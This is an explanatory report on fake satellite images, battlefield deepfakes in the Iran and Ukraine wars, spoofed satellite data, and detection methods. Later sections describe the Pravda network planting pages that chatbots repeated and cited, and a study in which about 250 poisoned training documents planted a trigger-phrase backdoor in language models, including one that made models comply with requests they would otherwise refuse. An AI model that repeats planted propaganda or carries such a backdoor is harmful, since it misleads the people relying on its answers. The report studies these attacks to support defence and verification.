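In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) studied what a dishonest supplier could do. They added a component to NASA's simulator for small satellites that imitated the *star tracker*, a sensor that uses the positions of the stars to determine which way a satellite is facing. The component sent false readings in the right format and at the right intervals, and the simulated ground station accepted them because the system checked the form of each message but not which component had sent it.

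These readings describe the satellite, not the scene below, but if they are wrong, software that relies on them could attach the wrong coordinates to a genuine picture. If a satellite 500 km up is pointing one degree away from its reported direction, it photographs a place almost 9 km from the intended one. Matching the picture to a map would reveal the mistake.

The attacker needs access to a component before launch and detailed knowledge of the satellite's internal messages. Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed case of such an attack in orbit. They are most concerned about small satellites, which use many parts from outside suppliers and often carry only one star tracker, with no second one to check it against.

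### False fires in NASA's data

The best-documented attack on the downlink concerns FIRMS, NASA's map of active fires, which has users in more than 160 countries. FIRMS relies partly on Terra and Aqua, satellites launched in 1999 and 2002 that measure visible and infrared light. NASA leaves their signals unencrypted so that scientists can receive them with their own equipment. Nothing in the signals proves that they came from the satellites, so a transmitter near a ground station could in principle overpower the real signal with false data.

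In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) ran a copy of NASA's processing software on altered recordings of California from 2015, when fires were burning there. When they changed some of the infrared readings, the software marked fires where there had been none, and when they evened out the readings, it marked no fires at all. They could also crash the software with badly formed data, which would stop the system from detecting fires.

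Inventing a fire was harder than hiding one. The software finds each reading's position by matching the visible-light picture to a map of the terrain, so an attacker does best to start from a genuine recording. The software also checks that a fire is hotter than its surroundings and is not on water. Hiding a fire only requires smoothing out the hot spots, which is simple enough to do as the data arrives. Hiding a fire would probably also do more harm, since a crew sent to an invented one would find nothing burning.

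This attack first causes errors in the software that automatically marks fires on the map, and those errors then reach everyone who uses the map. An attack on one ground station could mislead emergency services, researchers and companies that have never handled a satellite signal.

The team put the altered data directly into the software instead of transmitting it by radio. They estimated that radio equipment costing under $1,000 would be enough, but did not test this against a real receiving dish. An attacker would have to transmit at high power near the station, which makes the source easier to trace. The experiment is strong evidence about NASA's software but weaker evidence that someone could carry out the whole attack.

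Operators cannot add authentication to old satellites in orbit, and some new ones also lack it, including an American weather satellite launched in 2022, according to Salkield and colleagues. Encryption hardware uses scarce power and has to survive in space. Encryption also helps only if the keys stay secret, and South Korea's weather agency published the keys for one of its satellites on its website.

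To detect fake signals, ground stations can compare what several of them received from the same satellite, which forces an attacker to reach them all. They can also check that a signal came from the right satellite by looking for the small quirks that its transmitter's hardware leaves in the signal, a method that *Sticky Fingers* (2024) examines. Neither defence would expose the false star tracker, because the satellite's own transmitter sends the tracker's readings.

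### One city's look on another's map

An attacker can make a convincing fake satellite image without tampering with a satellite or ground station. In *Deep fake geography*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) generated satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, that made the city look like Seattle or Beijing. They made their own fakes because they could not get safe access to existing ones.

Their method was a type of *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. A *generator* makes images, and a *discriminator* tries to tell them from real ones. The version they used, CycleGAN, has two such pairs. One generator, G, turns a street map into a satellite image. The other, F, turns a satellite image into a street map. Training adjusts the generators to make this total as small as possible:

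total error = L(G) + L(F) + β × cycle error

cycle error = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a street map and y is a satellite image. L(G) and L(F) measure how well the discriminators detect each generator's fakes, and β is the weight on the cycle error.

The discriminators train G to produce pictures that look like the city it is learning from. The cycle error keeps the streets in place, because if G leaves a road out of the satellite image, F cannot restore it to the map and the error rises. After training on images of Beijing, G can take a map of Tacoma and draw buildings like Beijing's along Tacoma's streets.

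According to the University of Washington, the Seattle version had low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version had taller buildings with dark shadows. The roads stayed much the same in both, so either picture would match a street map even though the buildings had never existed. An untrained viewer might mistake the odd colours and shadows for poor image quality.

Zhao's team then tested whether software could recognise the fakes. *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as 4,032 genuine images from Google Earth and as many fakes, covering Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing. Zhao's team measured 26 features of each image, in three groups. Spatial features describe properties such as texture and detail, histogram features describe the range of colours, and frequency features reveal patterns that repeat too regularly. The table gives the results that *Geo-DefakeHop*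 reports for Zhao's method.

| Features used | Share of fakes detected | Share of flagged images that were fake | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 74% | 78% | 76% |
| Histogram | 86% | 73% | 79% |
| Frequency | 100% | 49% | 66% |
| All 26 | 92% | 83% | 87% |

With the frequency features alone, the software caught every fake, but only because it labelled practically every image fake. With all 26 features, it missed about 8 fakes in every 100 and wrongly flagged about 19 genuine images in every 100. Chen and colleagues give a slightly lower F1 score, 83%, in their introduction. Their own detector scored 100% on the same images, but all the fakes came from one type of network and three cities, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch fakes made in other ways.

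Simulated satellite images can also be useful. Zhao suggests using them to show how a city might grow or to fill gaps in the historical record, provided the publisher labels them clearly.

### From trained networks to typed requests

Zhao's method required maps and satellite pictures of a city, a training run and some programming. In *Fake Satellite Imagery*, Zhao (2020) published the training data, the resulting fakes and the detection code (1.79 gigabytes in total). The network changed the look of whole neighbourhoods and was not designed to destroy one chosen building in a picture while leaving the rest unchanged.

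General image models can now falsify a satellite image from one picture and a written request, with no training data or code. *Fact check* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, says AI tools make it "trivial" to take a real picture from Google Earth or Bing Maps and add signs of damage. Most of the image can remain genuine, including the coastline and main roads.

People faked satellite images before these models existed, and some still do it by hand. According to DW, Russia published faked satellite imagery of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Brady Africk, a satellite image analyst, told AFP in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that some recent fakes have the odd angles, blurred details and invented features of imperfect AI generation. Others are old pictures with damage pasted on.

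Even crude fakes may deceive people, because few know what a satellite image should look like. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification in Greece, told DW that most viewers would probably miss a small change. Africk adds that many people assume satellite images must be hard to fake because they are difficult to capture, although they are picture files like any other.

### The radar "in Qatar"

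During the 2026 war with Iran, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X. It said they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike destroyed it.

The place was really a US naval base in Manama, the capital of Bahrain. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025. It was genuine, but the caption put it in the wrong country. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version in which some buildings had changed shape. The same row of cars appeared in the same positions in both pictures, although the second supposedly showed the aftermath of an attack more than a year later.

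DW counted over 950,000 views of the original post. Other accounts copied the picture, and AFP reported millions of views across several platforms and languages. The picture deceived members of the public, and perhaps some of the people who passed it on, but the view counts don't measure how many people believed it. Neither report says whether the newspaper made the picture itself or knew that it was false.

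Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and The New York Times published pictures from Planet Labs and the European company Airbus that showed real damage there. The fake misrepresented a real attack, so it is harder to refute briefly than a picture of an event that never happened.

### A borrowed name

A poor fake can be more convincing when it appears to come from a real company. MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, publishes them only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. An account on X used its name and stolen logos to post pictures that supposedly showed oil fields burning in Qatar. The account dated from January 2026 and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". MizarVision had warned in February that any X account in its name was an impostor, and the account has since been taken down.

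One of its pictures showed the refinery at Ras Laffan in black and white, under a heavy filter. The oil tanks matched the real site on Google Earth, but the smoke had been added. The plumes were nearly identical, as if every explosion had happened at the same moment. As in the Bahrain case, the fake accompanied a real attack, in which Iranian missiles hit gas facilities in Qatar.

Impostors exploit the reputation of *open-source intelligence*, in which investigators draw conclusions from public material such as satellite images. Tal Hagin, an information-warfare analyst, told AFP that this work had offered a way around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that "disinformation agents" were now preying on it. Hagin identified a fake image that appeared to show jets bombing a decoy in Iran, the painted outline of an aircraft, while the real aircraft were elsewhere. The coordinates printed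 on the image were gibberish.

### Fewer genuine pictures

The simplest way to expose a fake picture is to compare it with a genuine one of the same place on the same date. When a picture of Niamey airport in Niger appeared to show the civilian terminal on fire after a militant attack, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help show that the picture was fake.

Such comparisons became harder during the war with Iran. DW reports that many commercial providers limited public access to high-resolution images so that nobody could use them to choose military targets, and argues that fabricated pictures increasingly filled the gap. This is plausible, but DW does not compare how many fakes appeared before and after the limits, and the war itself would have increased demand for dramatic pictures anyway.

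Some genuine images were still published despite the limits, including pictures of Bahrain. The limits mainly affected people who depend on public images, such as journalists and volunteer investigators. An army with its own satellites could still take its own pictures. A policy intended to keep data from one side's targeting staff therefore also made it harder for the public to detect fakes. The providers had no obvious way to avoid this except to release only selected images or to delay their release.

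### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, the source of the genuine picture that exposed the Tehran Times. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* that a user could zoom in on a place, press "create image" and type a description. His suggestions included Pompeii before the eruption and a shopping district on an empty plot in Tokyo.

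In AFP's tests, Google's AI tool produced pictures of a blast in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia, an Iranian nuclear site and an Islamic State camp in Syria, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that checks pictures from wars, said people were already using the tool to create military positions and to relabel buildings as schools.

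Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports Google's defence that the generated pictures carried a watermark and did not appear in the main Google Earth for other users. The shared archive therefore remained intact, and nobody who opened Google Earth to check a place would have found a fake there. But a screenshot can circulate on its own, and people who see it on X will not necessarily compare it with the original.

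Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, a day after the launch. It said professionals had put the tool to good use, but people were also sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It promised "stronger guardrails" but gave no date for the tool's return. A week later, Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026) described the tool as discontinued.

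The tool does not appear to have returned by the end of November 2026. It is not in Google's list of changes to Google Earth, which runs to 30 November, but that is weak evidence on its own because the tool's launch was not listed either.

Most of the examples in these reports are demonstrations by critics, and no report describes a picture from the tool deceiving a large audience during the one day it was available. Even with the tool withdrawn, anyone can still save a picture from Google Earth and give it to another image model. The tool removed that step and put the generator inside the program that investigators use as a reference. Henk van Ess, a specialist in digital investigations, objected particularly to putting it there, saying, "Google spent 20 years building the reference the world checks against."

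### The public or the analyst?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda doubts that fake satellite images on their own are likely to start wars or influence targeting, but he expects them to cause panic and confusion and to sway public opinion quickly. He used Google's tool to put a false Russian missile silo beside a real one and invited readers to tell them apart.

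Korda also describes how a fake could discredit real evidence. An army facing overwhelming evidence that it bombed a school could generate a picture of suspicious tunnels at the site. The picture would only have to make the genuine evidence look like one of two competing claims. Exposed fakes may have a similar effect, since someone who learns that the radar picture was false might conclude that Iran never hit the base in Bahrain. Both effects are plausible, but neither Korda nor the reports from the war measure them.

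Others worry more that fakes will deceive analysts. Todd Myers, an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2019 that people were already using GANs to alter scenes for "nefarious reasons" (quoted in Zhao 2022, *Deep Fake Geography*). Myers was in a position to know, but Zhao and colleagues could not obtain an example. Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, suggest that an adversary could hide a real military site or invent one. They say government analysts could check images against other satellites or sources, but that doing so routinely would take far too long.

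How easily a fake satellite image deceives an analyst depends largely on where the analyst gets images. An intelligence service with its own satellites has little reason to rely on an image from X, and it can photograph the place again. To deceive it, an opponent would have to tamper with an image before it reached the archive or put decoys on the ground. Smaller armies, aid agencies and newspapers are easier to mislead because they depend on images from others.

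The same distinction applies to software. In May 2026 Google Earth gained a tool that compares satellite data from two years and marks what has changed. The tool uses Google's own data, so a fake on social media cannot affect it, but if a false image got into that data, the tool might well mark invented damage as a real change.

*Firefly* is the strongest evidence that automatic analysis can accept false satellite data. NASA's software checked each fire for plausibility and still marked the invented ones as fires. But the researchers did not have to get their data in through a ground station's antenna, and they had a copy of the software to practise on. A real attacker might be able to practise too, because NASA makes the software available to academic users. Getting false data into the system would still take much more work than posting an edited picture.

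The known cases therefore support Korda's view of the main effect of these fakes. They are weaker evidence about how the fakes affect armies, because a military that acted on a fake image would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Fakes can also have an effect before they are checked. Getting a new commercial satellite image of a site may take hours or days, and clouds can delay it further. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, though not a satellite image, briefly unsettled financial markets. It was easy to check because the building stands beside busy roads just outside Washington. A fake image of a remote missile base would take longer to disprove.

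## What do deepfakes do in war, and how do they reach AI systems?

A false video can show a president ordering a surrender or a soldier raising a flag over a town, which a false satellite image cannot. In the war in Ukraine, such videos have drawn millions of views, but there is little evidence of how many viewers believed them. Their most serious reported effect has been to mislead the Russian command about where its own troops are. False reports and videos also reach AI systems, and this has been measured best in public chatbots.

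### Making a face, a voice or a battle

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes a research system called TREAD that makes one person appear to speak another's words. It needs a 15- to 20-minute video of an actor, plus a headshot and a voice recording of the target. Training takes several hours on hardware that may cost no more than $10,000. The actor can then record any speech, and the system turns it into a video of the target. TREAD uses GANs, the same kind of paired networks that Zhao's team used for its fake satellite images.

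Many newer video models use *diffusion* instead. During training, software mixes random noise into real clips:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

Here x₀ is the real clip, ε is the noise and x is the mixture. The value a runs from 1 (a clean clip) down to 0 (pure noise). The model learns to estimate ε from x and a description of the clip. To make a new video, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, following a written request. The user doesn't need an actor or have to train a model, and can often supply a picture or clip of a real place as a starting point.

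A voice-cloning model has already learned from many speakers how voices differ. It converts a recording of the target into numbers that describe the voice, then generates speech in that voice from any text. A short recording may be enough, and a published interview can provide one. The fact-checking site StopFake examined a fake video attributed to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front in Ukraine. The makers had combined a few frames from a real ISW video with stock footage and a copy of a researcher's voice.

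Cheap AI tools have also increased the output of disinformation campaigns. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the campaign Operation Overload made 150 videos between June 2023 and July 2024, and 367 between September 2024 and May 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 41. Researchers said most of the later videos used AI.

### A false order to surrender

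Byman and colleagues write that an army could use deepfakes to forge orders from enemy commanders, confuse soldiers and civilians, turn troops against one another, or discredit their leaders.

In the best-known false order, now mainly of historical interest, President Zelensky appeared in a video telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Pro-Russian hackers broke into a Ukrainian news outlet and planted the video on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). Byman and colleagues date it to 2 March. The figure wore Zelensky's usual olive shirt, and the video spread quickly on Telegram and the Russian social network VKontakte.

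No unit is known to have surrendered because of the video. Ukraine had warned the public to expect such a fake, and Zelensky's office disowned it at once. An order that reverses a country's policy is also easy to check, because the supposed speaker can appear and deny it.

A false order to a single company, in its commander's voice, might work better because the soldiers would have only minutes to check it. Byman and colleagues expect armies to use deepfakes in such targeted operations as well as in propaganda. Maurin's false call for help near Pokrovsk shows that a voice on the radio can get soldiers to move, although the voice was real. Public evidence of cloned voices used this way is scarce.

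### Weeping soldiers

In the autumn of 2025, as Russia tried to take the city of Pokrovsk, videos appeared of Ukrainian soldiers crying, begging not to go to the front or giving up their weapons. DW examined one in which a young man in the back of a military vehicle says he is 23 and has been sent to Chasiv Yar, though Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25. Users had posted it hundreds of times, with millions of views in total. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025), citing the news agency AFP, reports dozens of such videos in November alone.

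The videos continued into 2026. Euronews (2026) describes one in which a despairing soldier turns his camera to show a trench lined with dead and wounded. Sensity AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, found that the video was AI-generated. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* reports that Sensity identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos, with different themes for different audiences. Those for soldiers stressed that resistance was futile. The figure reached Ukrinform through a Ukrainian government body, which, like Sensity, had an interest in showing a large threat.

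These videos fit the Brookings category of division, since they present ordinary soldiers as victims of their own command. But many copies were clearly meant for people other than Ukrainian soldiers. An AFP analysis published by the fact-checking network GADMO (2026) found the videos in languages from Greek to Polish, and found that Russian- and Serbian-language print media had picked them up. Copies with Polish subtitles, for example, might make Polish voters less willing to pay for Ukraine's defence.

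None of these reports measures a change in desertion, recruitment or support for Ukraine.

The evidence that deepfakes are used to discredit leaders is more indirect. Byman and colleagues imagined videos of generals mocking their own dead. The false ISW video instead used the authority of an outside expert to discredit Ukraine. It claimed that Ukrainians had offered the institute up to $500,000 to publish false information about Pokrovsk. In another case that WIRED describes, Operation Overload altered a video of a French university lecturer so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for a far-right party.

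### Flags over towns Russia had not taken

Byman and colleagues also imagined a fake that shows enemy soldiers raising a flag in a city, so that the defenders think their position is lost and flee. In 2026 Russian sources began publishing very similar videos. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, a report for ISW, Bern (2026) counts 35 suspected AI-altered videos between June and August. Detection software rated at least ten of them as altered with high confidence. On 31 August, Ukraine still controlled most of the towns and villages presented as Russian-held in the videos.

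The videos exploit how outside analysts map the war. Analysts work out where a clip was filmed by comparing its buildings and roads with satellite images, a method called *geolocation*. If the clip shows Russian soldiers walking freely, they may mark the place as Russian-held. The makers of the fakes often keep a real background and add only the soldier and the flag. Geolocation then gives the correct place, which makes the false part look more credible.

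The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes one such video, from the village of Bilyi Kolodiaz in the Kharkiv region. The volunteer group GeoConfirmed found that someone had added a soldier with a flag to real footage from a reconnaissance drone. Measured against a satellite image of the same spot, the soldier was about three metres wide. In the video, he then vanished, followed by the flag. A week later Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of the village, while Ukraine's General Staff said Russian troops were still 10 km away.

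The videos also had a diplomatic use. On 3 and 4 July, Russian sources posted at least four suspected or confirmed fakes of soldiers waving flags in Kostyantynivka. On 3 July, Vladimir Putin held a televised-style meeting with commanders about advances there, and the next day, according to an aide, he stressed the city's capture in a call with President Trump. Bern concludes that the Kremlin was trying to influence the American view of the war. That is a reasonable reading of the timing, but the timing doesn't show that the videos affected Trump's opinion, since Putin could have claimed the city's capture without them.

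There is also no evidence that defenders fled because of a fake flag. Ukrainian soldiers in a town can usually tell whether they still hold their street. The fakes are more useful for deceiving people who are too far away to check, including senior officers in the army that made them.

### How false victories reach the Kremlin

In October 2026, Russian field commanders told Putin that they had taken Dobropillya. The defence ministry circulated a video of a soldier waving a Russian flag from a damaged building. An investigator noticed that the flag suddenly switched which edge was attached to the pole. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the capture, Ukrainian troops were still defending the city, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

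A source told the newspaper that when a unit falsely reports capturing a town, the report passes from its colonel to a general and on up to Putin. The staff then orders troops to hold the town and advance to the next one, although they are not there. If that account is right, a video that Russian soldiers made and their own superiors believed has done more military damage than the videos meant to frighten Ukrainians.

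The account comes from an anonymous source, but other evidence supports parts of it. The Insider quotes a pro-war Russian channel about a commander who hid his losses by sending flag videos to his superiors, until somebody noticed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. On 5 December the analyst Rob Lee said the army had removed a regiment commander near Dobropillya for passing off AI-altered videos as proof of advances. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) reports that ISW treats the dismissal as unconfirmed and cannot tell whether it is part of a wider reform.

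False battlefield claims predate AI. Russian military bloggers have long complained about "pretty reports", and Russian units also send men into a village in pairs just to film themselves with a flag. Ukrainian troops often kill these men. A generated video makes the trip unnecessary, which makes false claims easier and safer to produce.

Analysts disagree somewhat about who is behind the videos. In May, ISW saw them as part of a broader Russian information campaign, according to UNITED24 Media, and Bern calls the campaign deliberate. But Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, told the Financial Times that individual units seem to make the videos on their own initiative. Both views can be true, because a unit can make a fake to satisfy its superiors and the defence ministry can then repost it as propaganda.

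The fakes have also moved beyond flags. In *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, Katola (2026) reports on a clip from 15 November that claimed to show Russian artillery hitting Druzhkivka. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cited it as AI-doctored. The clip credited the 3rd Army Corps, which Bern had already linked to three suspected or confirmed fakes.

In all these cases, the fakes were meant for people, from social media users to senior officers.

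### Dismissing real footage

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the *liar's dividend*, because it helps a leader deny misconduct that a real video has captured. Soldiers who have learned to distrust videos of their commanders may likewise ignore a real order.

Byman and colleagues describe a video address in which Gabon's president appeared stiff and expressionless. Critics suspected a deepfake and questioned whether he could still rule, and the military then attempted a coup. The video may well have been genuine and the president ill. The case suggests that suspicion alone can do harm, although a president's illness could also encourage a coup on its own.

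In the 2026 war with Iran, fake funeral pictures, like the fake satellite images, accompanied a real event. Iranian authorities said that an air strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 165 pupils and staff. Thousands of mourners filled a public square for the funeral, which Al Jazeera filmed. A picture of parents burying their children also circulated, but *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) found that it was AI-made. In the picture, the same girl's portrait lay on two of the bodies. The user who first posted it said he had meant it as a symbol of the tragedy.

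Exposing the picture as false could cast doubt on the real strike, a risk that the false image of the base in Bahrain also carried. Neither Atkinson nor Byman and colleagues measure how often this happens.

Atkinson also traced a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv to an Instagram post whose caption described the video as AI-made entertainment. It became a deepfake only when other users reposted it without the caption and called it verified.

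### Tools that collect online posts

Nobody can read every post about a war, so analysts use software to collect posts, translate them, group them by place and summarise them. A summary can leave out the details that would expose a fake. For example, the summary "Video shows Russian soldier with flag in Bilyi Kolodiaz" omits the fact that the soldier in the video was three metres wide.

Software can also overcount copied reports. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a claimed capture happened at 1 to 10, and a report of it is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 2 to 10, or a probability of 17%. Five independent reports would raise them to 32 to 10, or 76%. If the five are copies of one video, the probability is still 17%, but software that treats them as independent will calculate 76%.

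ISW's warnings about AI-altered footage concern mistakes by human analysts. Organisations that use automated tools seldom publish the tools' errors, so it is unknown how often the tools have made the same mistakes.

### Chatbots that search the web

Chatbots offer better evidence because anyone can test them. Many search the web for pages that match the question and add the text of those pages to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. An attacker can therefore corrupt the answer without altering the model, by publishing a false page that ranks well in the search. This can work on the day the page appears.

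The best-known attempt to exploit this is the *Pravda network*, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites. It publishes almost no original content and mainly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to BGNES's *Russian misinformation infects AI chatbots*. In 2024 it published 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*.

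The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, inferred from how the network's sites behave that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI models, not human readers. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots (Meduza, 2025).

*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard questioned ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. All ten did so at least once, and seven cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

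The 33% applies only to questions about claims that NewsGuard already knew were false and present on the network, so it does not mean that a third of chatbots' answers about Ukraine contained propaganda. A chatbot is also most likely to draw on a planted page when the false claim is obscure, because its search finds few reliable pages about that claim.

The percentage also doesn't show how the claims reached the chatbots. The network copies material available elsewhere, so a chatbot might have taken the same claim from a Russian state news site or learned it in training. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles, which is the strongest evidence that the network itself had an effect and that the effect came through search. Developers have since replaced the models NewsGuard tested, so the figure describes chatbots from early 2025, not current ones.

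The network's pages can also reach chatbots through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them on Wikipedia and X as well as in chatbots' answers. A claim with a Wikipedia citation may look reliable, and Wikipedia is a common source of training data.

### How many documents poison a model?

A false page that enters a model's training data can affect the model long after its author has taken the page down. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, and for years this volume seemed to protect them. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would take far more documents.

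Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

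They measured the result with *perplexity*, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each *token* (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. A perplexity of 10 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

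The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The table compares 250 documents with the number that would make up 0.1% of the training text, assuming the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
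| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In these tests, the backdoor made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

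The experiment is strong evidence that a large volume of training data does not prevent a simple backdoor. But the largest model was small by the standards of commercial chatbots, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related test, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

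This experiment did not measure how many propaganda articles it would take to change a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question, and the number could be much higher than 250. The trigger phrase presumably appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model did not learn a different response to it from clean documents. A false claim about Kostyantynivka, however, would compete with every accurate report about the city.

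Ordinary security measures such as access controls and encryption do not address this kind of poisoning, as Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. These measures keep intruders away from stored data, but a poisoner can publish a page openly and wait for a developer to collect it. Sherman recommends filtering the training data and testing the finished model for backdoors. Such tests are difficult because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

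### From public chatbots to military systems

NewsGuard tested public chatbots, and Souly and colleagues mostly tested models they had trained themselves. Whether planted media has affected a classified military system is unknown.

A military assistant on a closed network cannot search the web, so a new page on a Pravda site would not reach it directly. But if its developers built it on a commercial or freely available model, it would inherit whatever that model had learned from the public web, possibly including a backdoor. To use the backdoor, the attacker would still have to get its trigger into something the system reads. The military's own fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor or leave it in place.

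Intelligence tools that monitor social media are probably more exposed, because they have to process what the enemy publishes. A Russian flag video could enter such a tool within minutes of release, with the correct location attached. An analyst who reads only the tool's summary cannot see the clues that someone watching the original clip might notice, such as the soldier's missing helmet or a flag that moves without wind.

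## Can a fake image be detected, or a real one proved genuine?

Someone who doubts a picture can look for signs that it is fake or for proof of where it came from. Detection software can examine any image but often fails on images unlike those it was trained on. Proof of origin is stronger evidence, but it requires a signed record or another picture of the same place.

### Signs of fakery

Some fakes are easy to detect. DW found that one supposed satellite image of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in a corner.

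An analyst can also check whether a picture is physically possible. If the caption gives a place, date and time, the analyst can calculate how high the sun was. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 20-metre oil tank on flat ground casts a shadow about 35 metres long, and the shadows of neighbouring tanks should point the same way. A similar measurement exposed the three-metre-wide soldier in Bilyi Kolodiaz.

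Other signs are statistical. Many generators enlarge a coarse image step by step, which can leave regular patterns that a camera doesn't produce. A *detector* is a model that learns such differences from labelled examples. Some detectors examine fine texture and noise, and others also examine the content, such as rows of tiny buildings in an unnaturally even grid. The detector gives each image a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more fakes but also flags more real images.

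### Unfamiliar generators and satellites

A detector may learn the quirks of one generator instead of a general difference between real and fake. Arndt, Dias and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States demonstrated this with satellite images in *GDD* (2026). They trained five detectors on the fakes Zhao's team had made. The detectors scored 98–100% on other images from that set, but only 45–64% on a new set with more modern fakes, where guessing would score 50%.

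Training on more varied images helped. The new dataset, GDD, has real images from several satellites and aircraft, and fakes from eight generators. The team used fakes from five of the generators to train the detectors and kept those from the other three for testing. In the hardest test, the real images also came from collections the detectors had not seen.

| Detector | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on new generators | Accuracy on new generators and new real images | Real images wrongly flagged in the hardest test | Fakes missed in the hardest test |
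|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% | 28% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% | 21% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% | 22% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% | 28% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% | 17% |

The hardest fakes to detect came from RSPaint, a program that redraws real satellite images with changes. The detectors missed 42–70% of these fakes. The fake picture of the base in Bahrain also started from a real image, so this result is probably a better guide to wartime fakes than the averages.

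The real images that caused false alarms often showed cloud, low contrast or empty landscape. Co-SPY flagged 272 of the 333 images from one collection as fake. This weakness matters for military use because missile bases and test ranges are often in empty country. Increasing the contrast reduced false alarms for two detectors but slightly increased them for DINOv3-sup, the best detector.

Related software is designed to mark which pixels someone has changed. One such program had an F1 score of 95% on images like those in its training data, but only 27% on GDD. After training on GDD, it reached 80%.

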